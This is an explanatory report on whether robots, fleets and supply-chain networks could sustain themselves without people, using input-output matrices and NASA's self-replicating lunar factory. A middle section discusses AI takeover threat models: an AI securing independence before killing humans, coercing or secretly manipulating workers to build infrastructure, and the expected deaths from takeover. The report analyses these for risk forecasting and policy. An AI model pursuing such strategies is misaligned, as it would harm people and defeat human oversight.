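# Unit-level and system-level self-sufficiency of robot fleets and supply chains

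## What does it mean for machines to be self-sufficient?

A machine or group of machines is self-sufficient, in the strict sense, if it can keep running and replace what wears out with no human input. Human input includes a technician's labor, an operator's decisions, and spare parts that people made in a factory on another continent. This standard can apply to a single robot, a factory, or a whole industrial system of mines, power stations, plants and transport, and the answer may differ at each level. These differences matter for forecasting how long AI systems will depend on people and for writing laws that keep them dependent.

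### Autonomy and self-sufficiency

A robot can be autonomous without being self-sufficient. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its surroundings and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. It distinguishes this from ordinary automation, in which engineers arrange the workplace beforehand so that few surprises occur. A welding robot works on a production line built to suit it, while a self-driving car has to cope with whatever is on the road. Both still need a mechanic when something breaks, because autonomy in this sense doesn't include upkeep.

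A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner can be autonomous without being self-sufficient, since it may run for months without an instruction but still need maintenance from its owner every week. According to *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025), a robot vacuum's autonomy consists of replacing the owner's direction about when and where to vacuum. The owner still has to maintain the machine. In iRobot's maintenance chart, *Roomba® Max 700 Series Care Procedure Frequency*, the owner's tasks include cleaning the filter and main brushes once a week (twice in a home with pets), wiping the charging contacts every two weeks and replacing the filter every two months. One of the docks empties the dust bin automatically, but into a bag that somebody has to change.

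People supply machines with five kinds of input: manual work, parts and materials, energy, decisions, and know-how. The vacuum cleaner needs all five. Cleaning its brushes is manual work. Its filters and bags are parts, which the owner only clicks into place but other people made and delivered. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run.

Decisions are easier to overlook, because the people who make them may be far away. The German company Vorwerk bought the robot-vacuum maker Neato in 2017, closed the brand in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud servers running for another five years. It took on a team of 14 people in Milan to do this, and few owners probably realized that their vacuum cleaners depended on that team. In October 2025 Vorwerk shut the servers down early. According to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, the robots lost app control, scheduled cleaning and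 mapping, and now run only in manual mode.

Know-how is even harder to pin down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much of a barrier it is. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, replies that companies stand to profit from training AI systems on this knowledge, and that a system that learns quickly enough could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both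 positions are untested conjectures.

Writers on robotics also use "self-sufficiency" in weaker senses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, divide autonomy into self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, which is operation without outside help. Their example of self-sufficiency is a Roomba, which can vacuum a room unaided. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) uses the word to mean energy autonomy, a mobile robot's ability to regain energy from its environment.

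Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, come nearer to the strict sense with bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and join at the ends by magnets. Under their rule, a robot could get physical help only from other robots made of the same components, and could take in only energy, robots and robot parts. A walking pyramid built from the modules shed a dead module and picked up a replacement. However, people had made the modules and steered them from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, whereas a Roomba steers itself but cannot change its own brushes.

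### Units, fleets and networks

Whether a system needs outside help depends on how one defines the system and its task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The cars were fully autonomous on the set course but might have been far from autonomous on a trip to buy groceries. Virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough.

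Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an opinion piece without peer review, draws the system boundary more widely. On his scale of 0 to 6, a vacuum cleaner by itself is at level 0 because it deteriorates and cannot restore itself. Vacuum cleaners and their users together form a system that does maintain itself, because people find the machines useful and keep making new ones. A system that includes people is not self-sufficient in the strict sense, but a machine's repair and replacement can come from outside it, and Lodwich's reasoning does not require the repairer to be human.

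This report distinguishes three sizes of system. A unit is one machine or one plant, considered apart from its suppliers and repairers. A fleet is a group of robots or vehicles operated together, such as one company's driverless taxis in one city. A network is a set of plants, fleets, mines, power stations and transport links that supply and repair one another.

A network of robots could be self-sufficient even if none of its robots is. Each robot might break down every week and need another robot to replace its elbow motor, but the network would keep running as long as repairs and replacements kept pace with failures. Lee, who is sceptical about most of this, grants that an AI could get by with robots that fragile if it needed only a thousand humanoid bodies.

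The opposite case is a factory that runs all night with nobody inside but depends on people throughout the rest of its supply chain, which a count of staff on the factory floor would not show. Its copper, for example, may come from a mine in Chile where machines do 99 per cent of the work. Lee remarks that such mines still need somebody in Chile to do the remaining 1 per cent.

### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

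*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) applied the network-level idea to AI. Cotra wrote the post in January 2026 for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in response to an argument over whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI). She thought it did not, and she wanted a milestone that people would find harder to water down. Her milestone is a set of AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry.

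The demands on such a population would grow with time. At first, its robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, so that it didn't power down. To multiply, it could first make its software more efficient to fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, it would have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations. Over longer periods, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science.

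Being able to copy itself indefinitely is a stronger condition for a network of machines than being able to maintain itself. A network that replaced every worn part but never increased its number of chips would be self-sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it would not meet Cotra's milestone. The weaker condition may be the more important one to monitor for safety, because a network that can maintain itself can already operate without people.

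Cotra's milestone also differs from a test of ability. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar thought experiment as a definition of AGI. As Coinlive reported it, all humans vanish, the AI receives a robot body, and it counts as AGI if it could then sustain civilisation independently. Cotra's version does not provide a body, so the result depends on deployment (what work people have actually handed over) as well as capability.

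In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines an AI that could build and maintain power plants using robots, in a world where people have kept that work for themselves. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time to save the grid it runs on, though Cotra grants that it might find an ingenious solution. Two countries could therefore run the same AI model but differ in whether the network around it is self-sufficient, and no laboratory test of the model would reveal the difference.

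Cotra expects this gap between capability and deployment to be short. Once AIs can handle every step of their own production, she argues, AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment will race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Lee expects firms to keep pairing cheap specialised robots with people, with a robot bolted to the floor doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest, and to scale up these pairs. Accordingly, Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

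Lee's argument conflates two reasons for employing people: no machine can do the task, or a suitable machine costs too much. In the second case, the firm might manage without the person, at greater expense, if it had to. Only jobs of the first kind would stop a network from surviving the loss of its workers, and payroll records don't show which jobs those are.

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, which she expects to be more directly useful for policy. These differ in how many people an AI population still needs and how skilled those people must be. An AI population that needs a thousand people of no particular skill, who wear cameras and earpieces and move their hands as an AI directs, depends on humans much more loosely than one that needs a thousand experienced chip engineers. Lee agrees that a society relying on unskilled people directed by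 AIs could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of them, because the jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles.

Cotra cares how many people an AI population needs because, once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do occasional tasks and nobody can be sure how replaceable they are.

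### Why dependence on people bears on AI risk

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a reply from the research group AI Impacts, argues that the AI would probably lose as well, because it would have killed the people who sustain it. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Its data centres draw power from a grid that people operate and that has many parts that break. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip on which most large AI models run, lasts about five to seven years. Replacing one requires a supply chain whose steps are spread around the world, with a few firms controlling each step and engineers carrying much of the necessary knowledge in their heads.

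AI Impacts concedes that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all of this without people, but an AI with long-term goals would then be risking those goals on skills it had never tried. Good robotic hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and cannot make a chip. The AI could practise first, but that would mean manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid, which people would notice more easily than deception about its aims. It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would then need the cooperation of a large and widely scattered group. AI Impacts suspects that an AI indifferent to its own survival would have no long-term goals, which weakens the usual reason for expecting it to seize power.

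Some readers on the forum LessWrong were not persuaded. One argued that any AI able to kill everyone in an instant would have secured its independence beforehand. Another thought that it might keep a fraction of humanity at work, or own enough automated industry to have years to learn how to do the repairs. A third described a cruder system that does enormous damage without thinking ahead and later needs maintenance when nobody is left to provide it. This last case is a problem for AI Impacts' argument because dependence deters only an AI that foresees the consequences, and the group itself admits that murder-suicide remains possible. The argument does support the narrower claim that an AI that plans for the long term has a reason to keep at least some people alive while it depends on them.

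Cotra also starts from the premise that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but she takes little comfort from it. AIs might take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building the missing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. She therefore warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

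An AI's need for human workers protects people mainly from extinction rather than from takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that, if AIs did take over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and the chance of literal human extinction would be around 25 per cent. These figures are one author's judgement, but they imply that a takeover would probably leave some people alive. The AI's need for workers would not give those people back their control.

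A government might still decide to preserve machines' dependence on people by law, and it would then have to choose whether to regulate individual units or the whole network. Unit-level rules might forbid robots that can repair themselves or require staff in every plant. Each robot in a self-sufficient network might comply with the ban on self-repair, because other machines do the repairs. The staffing rule would apply even to an unstaffed warehouse that could not last a month without human suppliers. Network-level rules might cap the total number of robots or reserve certain links in the supply chain for people. Somebody would then have to establish where the network ends and whether it still depends on people.

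## How can a network need no people when every plant in it needs help?

Machines that all need outside help can do without people in three ways. They might repair one another, build one another's replacements, or have enough idle time to take over the jobs that people still do.

### Repair, replacement and spare capacity

In an invented example, the four plants in a network need 40, 120, 60 and 30 hours of outside repair a week. At first, people do all 250 hours. Then a shared depot of repair robots opens and takes over 240 of them, leaving people with 10. Later, the depot takes over those 10 as well. The network now needs no human repair hours, although each plant still needs as much outside repair as before, including 120 hours a week at the neediest.

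Cutting human work from 10 hours to 0 matters more than cutting it from 250 to 10. Suppose people spend the last 10 hours on a job that no robot can do, such as realigning a laser that every plant relies on. Without them, the network would still stop, as it would have when people did all the repairs. It might run for longer first, depending on how long the laser stays aligned.

The depot's robots need repairs too, say another 25 hours a week. If people do this work, the network still depends on them, but at the depot instead of the plants. If the depot's robots repair one another, human hours fall to zero, but the depot must supply 275 hours of work a week instead of 250. Mutual repair removes the need for people only if the chain of helpers forms a loop and the machines in it can do at least as much work as they all require.

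A fleet can sustain itself even if none of its robots can be repaired. If 1,000 such robots each last exactly one year and together build 1,100 robots in that time, the fleet grows, and at the same rate it will have about 2,600 robots after ten years. Its growth depends on how many successors an average robot builds before it fails. If that number were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the fleet would shrink to about 350 robots in ten years. Species of annual plants persist by the same kind of replacement, although every individual dies within the year.

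Short-lived machines may even suit a fast-growing network. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. The likely reason is that the extra material and effort needed to make a machine last thirty years could instead build more machines now, which could multiply many times within those thirty years.

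Spare capacity is harder to notice, because people are still at work. In another invented case, five people between them spend 200 hours a week sorting scrap at one plant, while robots elsewhere in the network stand idle for 500 hours a week. The robots can sort scrap too, but take twice as long. If the five people left, the robots could do their work in 400 hours and still have 100 to spare, so the network needs none of the human labour the plant uses. With only 300 idle robot hours, the robots could cover 150 of the human hours, and the network would need people for the other 50.

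Idle robot hours only count if the robots can reach the plant, have the right tools and aren't already on standby for breakdowns. Restrepo (2025) describes a more extreme case of people working without being needed, in an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people, who would still have jobs even though growth no longer depended on them.

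### The input-output test

No matter how the machines support one another, the network as a whole has to make at least as much as it uses. Economists can check this with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry needs from the others. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would require in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

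Consider an invented network that makes three products: energy, parts and robots.

| Input used up | Per unit of energy | Per unit of parts | Per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Parts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each column lists the inputs needed to make one unit of a product. Building one robot takes 0.2 units of energy, 0.4 units of parts and 0.1 of a robot. The 0.1 accounts for wear, since building ten robots uses up the working life of one. Economists write such a table as a matrix, A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i needed to make one unit of product j.

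Suppose the network makes 100 units of each product in a year. It uses 60 units of energy (10 to make energy, 30 to make parts and 20 to make robots), 80 units of parts and 40 robots. This leaves a surplus of 40 units of energy, 20 units of parts and 60 robots, so the network can supply itself.

A different mix of output could have left a shortage. If the network had made 200 robots and 100 units of each of the other products, it would have needed 120 units of parts but made only 100. So a shortage at one mix doesn't prove that the network cannot supply itself. Nobody could try every possible mix, but the largest eigenvalue of A makes that unnecessary.

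The largest eigenvalue of A is the fraction of each product that the network uses up when the mix of output is adjusted to make that fraction the same for every product. Here the balanced mix is about 146 units of energy and 175 units of parts for every 100 robots, and the network uses up about 60 per cent of each product. (More precisely, the eigenvalue is 0.596, the largest solution of λ³ − 0.4λ² − 0.11λ − 0.004 = 0.) When the largest eigenvalue is below 1, some mix of output leaves a surplus of everything. If every figure in the table doubled, the eigenvalue would double to about 1.19. Even at the balanced mix, the network would then use up 119 units of each product for every 100 it made, and it would run down.

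When the eigenvalue is exactly 1, an economy makes just enough of each commodity to meet its industries' own needs, which HET Website's *The Closed Leontief System* describes as "perfect self-replacement". Such a network could keep going, but it would fall short of Cotra's milestone and could never recover its former size after an accident.

Economists often state the test as the Hawkins-Simon condition, which uses determinants instead of eigenvalues. It applies to the matrix I − A, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The entries of I − A give the net effect of making one unit of each product. The condition requires a positive determinant for every top-left square block of this matrix, starting with a single entry and adding one product at a time. Here the determinants are 0.9 for energy alone, 0.66 for energy and parts, and 0.486 for all three products.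 The 0.9 means that making a unit of energy leaves 0.9 units after subtracting the energy consumed. The 0.66 is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2, and it would turn negative if energy and parts production used so much of each other's output that the pair consumed more than it made.

In *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, Giorgi (2023) proves that the determinant and eigenvalue conditions are equivalent, and notes that mathematicians know of more than 60 equivalent conditions. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) applies both to an economy of agriculture and manufacturing. The determinants are 0.6 and 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the economy meets both conditions.

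An economy with workers in every plant can pass this test easily, because the matrix normally covers only the goods and services that industries buy from one another, and labour enters separately. The test is relevant to self-sufficiency only if machines do all the work and A includes their wear and upkeep. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adapts the official US tables in this way by adding a sector that builds robot bodies and another that sells computing. Every industry then buys from these sectors in proportion to the labour it now employs.

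The table must also include every other essential input. If the robots need a chip that only an outside factory makes, a table that omits chips still gives an eigenvalue of 0.60, but the network cannot build robots once its chips run out.

### Human labour in the supply chain of an unstaffed plant

The same table can show the opposite mismatch, in which a plant employs nobody but depends on people elsewhere. Suppose the power stations and parts factories in the invented network have no staff, and people work only in the robot factory, where they spend 0.05 hours (three minutes) on each robot. Energy still takes human labour, because the power stations wear out robots that people helped to make. A count of the power stations' staff would put that labour at zero.

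The embodied labour of a product is the human work in it once one counts all its suppliers, and their suppliers. The formula is:

v = l(I − A)⁻¹

Here the row vector l = (0, 0, 0.05) gives the hours that people put directly into one unit of each product. The entry in row i and column j of the Leontief inverse, (I − A)⁻¹, is the total amount of product i that the network must make to deliver one unit of product j to somebody outside. Multiplying l by this matrix gives v, the embodied hours in one unit of each product.

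The inverse adds up a supply chain step by step. Delivering one unit of energy uses up 0.1 of a robot at the power station. Making the energy, parts and robots that the station consumes uses up another 0.06 of a robot. The step before that adds 0.035, and so on. *Sandpile Economics* (2026) writes this sum as I + A + A² + A³ + ..., where each higher power of A goes one step further back. Because the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the steps shrink and the sum converges, here to about 0.247 robots per unit of energy. At 0.05 hours of human work per robot, each unit of energy takes about 0.012 hours.

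| Product | Direct human hours per unit | Robots the network must make per unit delivered | Embodied human hours per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 0.247 | 0.012 |
| Parts | 0 | 0.432 | 0.022 |
| Robots | 0.05 | 1.358 | 0.068 |

A robot embodies more than 0.05 hours because producing the energy and parts that went into it wore out other robots. When the network makes 100 units of everything, people spend 5 hours in the robot factory, and the surplus of 40 units of energy, 20 units of parts and 60 robots embodies the same 5 hours.

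The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) also gives a version of the formula, with a row of 1s in place of the labour figures, to score the points in a network. Each point's score depends on the scores of the points that link to it. Embodied labour is recursive in the same way, because a product contains human work if people help to make it or if anything it consumes contains human work. In the invented network, every product uses some of every other, so labour in any one plant adds to the embodied hours of every product, and those hours fall to zero only if nobody works in any plant.

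A network can depend completely on people even when its embodied labour is small. A unit of energy embodies only 0.012 hours of human work, about 44 seconds, but if people stopped making robots and no machine took their place, the power stations would eventually wear out their last robots. A large amount of embodied labour would not prove dependence, because it counts all the human work a network uses, including work that idle robots might be able to do instead.

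### Can part of the economy grow on its own?

A network without people would presumably begin as part of today's economy and would have to separate from the rest. Input-output tables are useful here because, as *Spectral influence in networks* (2023) points out, such a table is also a graph in which each industry is a point and each flow of goods is an arrow showing which industry depends on which.

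In January 2026 a manufacturing engineer made an argument of this kind online, in reply to the blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). The engineer disputed the claim that automating a fraction X of the economy can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − X). By that formula, if machines did 90 per cent of the work, output could grow at most tenfold, because the remaining 10 per cent would limit the total. Programmers know the formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

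The engineer objected that this assumes every sector of the economy has to expand at the same rate. A tenfold increase in mining would not require ten times as many lawsuits. Manufacturing outgrew agriculture during the industrial revolution, partly because farm machinery freed workers for the factories. So a group of industries could grow on its own if it didn't rely on the industries that stood still. The engineer imagined automated mines and factories building more mines and factories. Their growth would depend only on raw materials, the speed of the machinery and the supply of a few purchased inputs, such as semiconductors or rare earths.

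In matrix terms, the claim is that A contains a block of zeros. If the automated industries are listed before the rest of the economy and buy nothing from it, their columns contain only zeros in the rows for the rest. Giorgi calls a matrix that can be arranged this way decomposable. The eigenvalue of the automated block then determines whether that block can supply itself, whatever happens outside it. Hospitals could buy energy and robots from the invented network without changing its eigenvalue of 0.60, although their purchases would come out of its surplus.

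Commenters doubted that anyone could find such a block of manageable size. One argued that nearly every industry depends, directly or indirectly, on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other staples, usually within three steps. An automated enclave in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these at competitive prices before it could separate from the world economy. By then it would be at least as large as the economy of a big country and would contain most kinds of industry, so Amdahl's law would roughly hold inside it.

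Another reader thought that this confused two claims. Most of the economy may depend on staples, but it doesn't follow that most of it consists of making them. Education, health care, tourism and retail account for a lot of output, and machines need very little of any of them. The first commenter denied having made the second claim, and agreed that the enclave would be a very dull country without fine cheese, wine or art. The engineer accepted that the enclave would be very big, though much smaller than today's economy, and that the 1/(1 − X) limit would apply until the chains of dependence closed.

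They no longer disagreed much about the structure of the economy, but they still disputed how many industries the block must contain, which is an empirical matter, and whether machines could take over the labour that currently ties almost every industry to people. The engineer's case depends on AI becoming able to build and tune production equipment reliably. One commenter replied that labour is not a single input, since an airline pilot cannot retrain as a paediatrician in a day. Another had heard that Tesla struggled to get industrial robots to handle cloth and other flexible sheets. The engineer answered that manufacturers can change the product, for example by replacing loose wires with rigid conductors, and that they already form a refrigerator's foam inside its walls instead of handling it in sheets. If redesign works often enough, the supply chain could do without people even if robots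 cannot do every job it now involves.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the remaining human tasks matter much more. Tasks are "weak links" that substitute poorly for one another, so people's slowly improving work limits output even after machines have taken over most tasks. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 and 19 per cent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti expect the numbers to change. They jokingly call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation the paper's weak link.

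Binder is less worried about the last few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By then, he thinks, machines could probably do the remaining tasks as well. The 1/(1 − X) formula gives the same 20-fold figure when X is 95 per cent, but he considers that ample room for growth, while others treat it as a limit.

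These arguments are mostly about growth, and a network can grow for a long time while depending on people. An economy that had expanded 20-fold with people doing one task in 20 could still fail without them. The enclave has the same problem with the semiconductors it buys. If each robot needs one chip and outsiders sell 5,000 chips a year, the enclave can build 5,000 robots a year, but it can build none if the outsiders disappear and it has neither a stockpile nor a substitute.

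### What the test leaves out

The eigenvalue doesn't show how much the network could grow in a year, because A is the same whether a round of production takes a month or ten years. It only gives the growth per round. If the invented network put all its output back into production, it could grow by a factor of 1/0.596, or about 1.68, each round. According to *The Least Eigenvalue of the Input Coefficients Matrix*, the largest eigenvalue determines an economy's "turnpike" growth rate, the fastest rate at which all its industries can grow together.

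To calculate how fast a network can grow, one has to know how much equipment each industry needs, how fast it wears out and how long new equipment takes to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds all three, so output has to cover replacements and new equipment as well as everyday inputs, and materials in half-built factories produce nothing until construction ends. With real US data, the resulting doubling time is roughly a year. Construction delays can also stop a network from sustaining itself. A network that can make its own transformers will still lose power if a new one takes two years to build and the last spare fails after one.

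Stocks can make a network look more self-sufficient than it is. A network that needs 100 chips a year and cannot make any could run for five years on a stock of 500 before the shortage showed. A network that passes the test may still lack the stock to get started, since a robot factory that uses robots has to get its first ones from somewhere. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a transition in which investors supply an autonomous sector with outside goods and the sector reinvests everything it makes. The amount they supply affects the sector's size at any given date, but not its long-run growth rate.

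The basic model also treats recipes as fixed. Watkins, of San José State University, describes it as one in which inputs are directly proportional to production. It therefore leaves out switching from copper to aluminium when copper runs short, so a real network might survive a shortage that would shut it down in the model. Today's recipes also include things that only human workers need. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the examples of a mining company's staff lunches, its managers' offices and the driver cabs on its vehicles, none of which the company would need after full automation. Replacing people could also add to the recipe, because the plant may need sensors, grippers and spare machines that it didn't have to buy before.

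An industry could have all the machines it needs to make more machines and still depend on people to finance it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) distinguishes machines' technological ability to replicate from automation's financial ability to pay for itself. It defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and artificial labour are enough to fund continued automation. Before that point, automation relies partly on savings from human wages, which it may be reducing. The need for financing constrains firms in a market economy, but it would not stop a physically self-sufficient network from running after every investor had died.

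The table captures know-how only indirectly, because a column of A lists inputs but not the instructions for using them. The experienced engineers in Lee's Taiwanese example would appear in l as hours of labour, counted the same as anyone else's, and their absence would show up later as waste. If the machines that replaced skilled people in the invented network spoiled two out of every three parts, each usable part would take three times the inputs, and the largest eigenvalue would rise from 0.60 to about 1.09. The network could then no longer sustain itself, even though it had the same plants and robots as before.

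## How large would a network without people have to be?

Nobody knows how small a network of machines could be and still replace everything in it that wears out. Estimates run from a 100-ton factory to the whole world economy, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the machines can get from outside. A network can be smaller if it gets the parts that are hardest to make from outside.

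### NASA's lunar factory

The 100-ton figure comes from a 1980 NASA summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's design for a "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. Guided by radio beacons, mining robots would dig the soil and paving robots would melt some of it into foundation slabs. The slabs would support a chemical plant, a workshop for parts and electronics, and an assembly section. A central computer would run the factory, and a canopy of solar cells would power it. After a year of unpacking, the factory would cover a disc 120 metres across and make its own weight in new components every year.

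The team chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much. The equipment also set a lower limit on size. For example, the acid plant that extracts metals from the soil would have needed a different design below about one ton. The team's estimates for the factory's parts total between 63 and 146 tons, with the workshop alone ranging from 0.14 to 20 tons. The team regarded these numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

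The team called a factory's ability to meet all its own needs "closure", and tested for it by asking whether the factory could make every kind of part it contained, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make ball bearings might have the materials for only 90 of the 100 it needs, or it might take two years to make all 100 when the old ones fail after one year. The team also distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A lunar factory that made all its own parts under the control of operators on Earth would have closure of matter but not of information.

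Answering these questions takes many rounds of design, because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own, and making those may require more machines. The list of parts stays finite only if each kind of part adds, on average, fewer than one new kind. This resembles the eigenvalue test for input-output tables, except that it counts kinds of part instead of quantities. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part. If each adds half a new kind on average, the complete list has 2,000. At 0.9 it has 10,000, and at 0.99 it has 100,000. The average would be very hard to measure, and mistaking 0.99 for 0.9 could make the network look ten times simpler than it is.

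If people count as part of the system, closure already exists. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a kind of organism in which humans and machines together reproduce the whole. They expected machines to take over more and more of the work, but thought it highly unlikely that industry on Earth would remove people completely in the near term, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected and people might want to keep others. In a companion paper on the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) also observe that a machine economy with people living in it can replicate itself.

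In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle quote a stronger version of this point, that all the factories in the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, or nothing would explain where the present ones came from. Critics had objected that those factories include people, and that the system would soon die out if the people did not reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day abolish ageing, so a workforce that never had children could last indefinitely. They add that a system that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

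Both replies keep the people, so neither shows that the factories could run without them. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves unsupervised, as an example of control without people. However, a virus copies itself on a computer that people built and maintain.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element in its own machinery. For a single element, the formula is:

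R = O / (E × I)

R is the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machinery. O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the chemical plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93 for every element.

Suppose a machine is half iron and one-thousandth copper by weight. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. A kilogram of machinery takes about 4 kg of soil for its iron and 75 kg for its copper. A factory that processed only 4 kg would have all the iron it needed but about 5 per cent of the copper. If it had every other material, it would be 99.9 per cent closed by weight but would not have enough copper wire for its motors.

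The team ran the calculation for three possible compositions of the factory.

| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kg of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial consumption, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for over 90 per cent closure. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the remainder would take between ten and a thousand times as much raw material. They concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. Where full closure was essential, they recommended building the factory from elements common in the local soil.

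Complex parts raise a similar problem. Earlier studies of space manufacturing estimated achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent, but for factories that made products such as solar cells and did not copy themselves. The rest would be "vitamin parts", named after the nutrients a body needs in small amounts but cannot make. Freitas and Gilbreath expected these to include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make.

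Chips are the most extreme case. Freitas and Merkle cite Friedman's remark that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, and they put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1 by weight. A network that imports its chips does not need that equipment or the plants that supply and repair it. Ball bearings need hard steel and accurate grinding, and the grinding machine itself needs good bearings. A precision instrument has to be more accurate than the parts it checks, so an ordinary workshop cannot make one to its usual standard.

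The usual measure of closure understates the problem because it is based on weight. This measure, the Tukey ratio, which the NASA team adopted, is the weight of outside supplies divided by the weight of everything the system needs to copy itself. A network with a ratio of 1 per cent may still lack its most complicated industry if that 1 per cent is chips.

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery, an aerospace engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to eliminate the need for such parts. He argues that a network can reach closure only by reducing the variety of its materials, parts and processes. He starts from RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. He considers the motor the most important of these because lathes, drills, pumps and vehicles all consist largely of motors and moving joints.

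His prototypes needed much more work. One motor had too much friction because its plastic parts were printed in coarse layers. A metal version turned only about once a second. He also printed the steel core layers for a more conventional motor, but the struts joining them would let stray currents through.

Ellery rules out computer chips because a modern foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex processes, which he considers totally infeasible for a self-replicating system. His factory would instead use vacuum tubes, the bulky glass components of early computers, as well as selenium light sensors and a small set of iron alloys.

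He says this means giving up present-day computer technology and software. Such a factory might suit a lunar mine, but not a network that relies on advanced AI to replace managers and engineers, because that AI needs the chips the design leaves out. The AI could direct the factory from a data centre on Earth, but the data centre and its supply chain would then be part of the network, which would no longer be small.

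Ellery also keeps one import on purpose. Making the factory's silicone insulation requires hydrogen chloride, and both chlorine and sodium are scarce on the Moon. The factory would recycle its supply, but presumably each new copy would need its own first batch of salt from Earth, so whoever controlled the salt could stop the factories from multiplying. Withholding it would affect existing factories much less, since they would need more salt only to replace losses.

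### Small machines that buy in complex parts

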